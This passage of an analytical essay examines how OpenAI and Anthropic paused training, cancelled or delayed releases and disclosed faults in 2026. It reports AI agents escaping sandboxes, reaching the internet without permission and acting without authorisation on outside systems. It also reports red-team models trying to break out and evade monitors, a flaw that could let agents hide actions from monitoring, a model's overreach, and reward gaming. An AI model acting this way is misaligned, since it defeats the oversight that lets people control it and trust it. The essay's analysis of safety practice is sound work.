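The sequence resembles clusters of car recalls, in which the company that goes first suffers most. By 30 July, OpenAI's incident had already taken much of the attention, so Anthropic may have waited until disclosure would do it less harm. An equally plausible, innocent explanation is that one company's incident gives the others a reason to look through their old records. We could tell the two explanations apart if we knew when Anthropic first recognised the intrusions.

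Unlike an ordinary pause in training, halting the evaluations meant that Anthropic learned less about what its models could do in an attack. Halting them was reasonable because the tests were causing the harm, but the loss of safety information made repairing the test environments urgent.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI's repairs after July didn't prevent another escape. On 18 August, it wrote that it had designed its new controls so that a single compromise would not let a model reach the internet without permission. About a month later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had said it had only started to put the stronger requirements in place, so the new controls may not yet have covered the environment that failed. Either way, it had restarted its largest training run before the protection was complete.

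The press and OpenAI give different start dates for the second pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's account that it resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which puts the start on 20 September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI decided to pause on Friday 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the rest later, in which case the wider pause lasted about six days.

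The conflicting dates affect how we judge the role of publicity. By OpenAI's account, it began to act five days before outsiders knew anything, but the press's dates put the start of most of the pause on the day the company was already facing awkward questions about something else.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the two main changes as offline training environments and large-scale red-teaming. In the red-teaming, OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), move between systems, communicate across tasks meant to be separate, and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut work down. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while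 concealing their activity" from its monitors.

This evidence is useful because it comes from a direct attempt to reproduce the failure. A test of a model's good behaviour can be unreliable if the model recognises the test, but when agents are told to break through a barrier and fail, the result is evidence that the barrier can stop them. The evidence is still limited, because OpenAI's conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to find, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The attackers were also OpenAI's current models, while the training was meant to produce stronger ones.

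Two separate searches could give an estimate of how many flaws remain, which a count of known flaws can't provide on its own. Suppose two teams each find 10 flaws, and five of these are the same. The second team has found half of the flaws that the first team found, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 20, of which the teams have found 15 and missed about five. If the teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the true total is higher.

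METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. The review's findings neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's judgement on 1 October, so the public case for resuming training rests on OpenAI's own tests.

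OpenAI waited 22 days after resuming to announce that it had. A rival that had slowed down because of OpenAI's pause would have stayed slow for those three weeks even though the pause was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, pacing could survive three weeks of hidden progress, but real companies may be less patient. OpenAI said in September that it expected to need more pauses, which makes it more valuable to announce promptly when they end.

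### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While OpenAI was repairing its training environments, it also faced overreach in a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, the press reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release.

The two decisions make a better comparison than most because the same company made them at almost the same time, under the same scrutiny and with the same rivals. The fault in the training environment was a hole that let a model get out. Engineers could look for the hole and close it, and they finished in 11 days. The fault in GPT-6.1 was a behavioural tendency that came with a better ability to finish tasks, and OpenAI abandoned the release. This fits the idea that difficulty matters, since holding a model back to fix it makes sense only if the fix is likely to succeed before the model is out of date.

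OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by cancelling the update, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra without the improvement. In that respect, the cancellation was like the GPT-4o rollback, except that OpenAI found the fault before customers did. A developer with no earlier model to sell would have been under much more pressure to release.

OpenAI faced close competition. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than a week before the news of the cancellation. The risk of falling behind rivals would have been a reason to release GPT-6.1 quickly, so OpenAI either expected little gain from the model or thought the fault was bad enough to outweigh that gain.

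It is unclear what happened to the fault afterwards. On 2 December, OpenAI announced that its models would remain available in Grok Build, a coding tool owned by SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that these would include "the more capable Astra and Sol 6.2 models." The higher version number shows that OpenAI kept updating the family, but a new model could have the same tendency as GPT-6.1, a weaker form of it, or none.

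### A delay without an incident

Anthropic delayed its next model because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", in Amodei's words, quoted by StanislavKrym. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that there had been no incident and no credible concern about one.

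Much of the work was ordinary security engineering. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that Anthropic set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably.

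Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders did not see the original November date or the work that is supposed to end the delay. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post also notes that the company kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The delayed model would not have earned money until much later.

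These criticisms are fair, but the delay still had value. Stopping current products would not have protected the next model's weights, so Anthropic was right to postpone training for this repair. The same blog post also contains the best evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. A company can face legal action over false statements in a prospectus, so this statement binds Anthropic more than an essay does.

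The share price is weak evidence of the cost. It rose about 7 percent on 30 November, when news outlets reported the delay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, and investors had been able to read about the delay for five weeks. Researchers who study recalls measure losses around the first announcement, but Anthropic made its first announcement before its shares were trading.

An earlier public position may have contributed to this delay, which no rule required and public exposure of a fault can't explain. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that work on risks could keep up. If Anthropic had then started its next model on schedule with safeguards it considered inadequate, at least its employees would have noticed the contradiction.

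Anthropic may also have found the delay easier because OpenAI had paused training and cancelled a release shortly before. OpenAI did not reveal that it had resumed until 23 October, three days before Anthropic's prospectus came out. If Anthropic made its decision while it thought OpenAI was still paused, the delay would have seemed less of a risk to its lead than it was.

But Anthropic had also accepted delays in less favourable conditions. Tech Trenches cites a post by Amodei saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead many times. He is describing his own company's sacrifices, and nobody outside it knows how long the lead would have lasted.

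### Did developers fix public faults sooner?

According to the signalling argument, a developer will work harder on a fault that outsiders know about than on one it could keep to itself. The GPT-4o rollback supports this. But years of publicity haven't led to a fix for prompt injection, because nobody knows how to make one.

Developers have also acted quickly on faults that were still private. Anthropic reacted within days to the reward gaming it found in February 2026, roughly six months before the public heard about it. According to OpenAI's dates, the September pause also began before anyone outside the company had heard of the escape. These cases contradict the strongest form of the prediction. The version that allows for quiet repairs fits better, since Anthropic could discard part of a training run without customers noticing, while customers would notice if a developer withdrew a product.

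Publicity may do more to make developers look for faults than to make them repair those faults. After the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents might have stayed undiscovered if one victim had not spoken up. The number doesn't show how long OpenAI knew of each incident before it told the organisation concerned, and even prompt warnings would not show that it repaired the faults promptly.

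Developers may also delay releasing a fix because they don't know that the fault is dangerous. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that it created a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI reported the danger. As with GM's stronger ignition switch, a fix can exist for months without reaching users because nobody has connected it to the harm. An AI developer could likewise delay releasing a model whose new training happens to remove a dangerous behavior.

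The record is too limited to measure how much publicity speeds up a fix. Apart from prompt injection, every episode in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have had more faults than other developers or just reported more. In most cases, the companies also decided which day counted as the discovery.

Faults that companies never disclose could reverse the comparison between public and private repair times. Suppose a developer finds ten private faults on the same day. It fixes and announces five of them after one month, and a year later it has neither fixed nor mentioned the other five. An outsider would calculate an average repair time of one month, but the true average would be at least six and a half months. If public faults took three months on average, the outsider would conclude that secrecy speeds up repairs, even though the private faults in this example took more than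 twice as long to fix.
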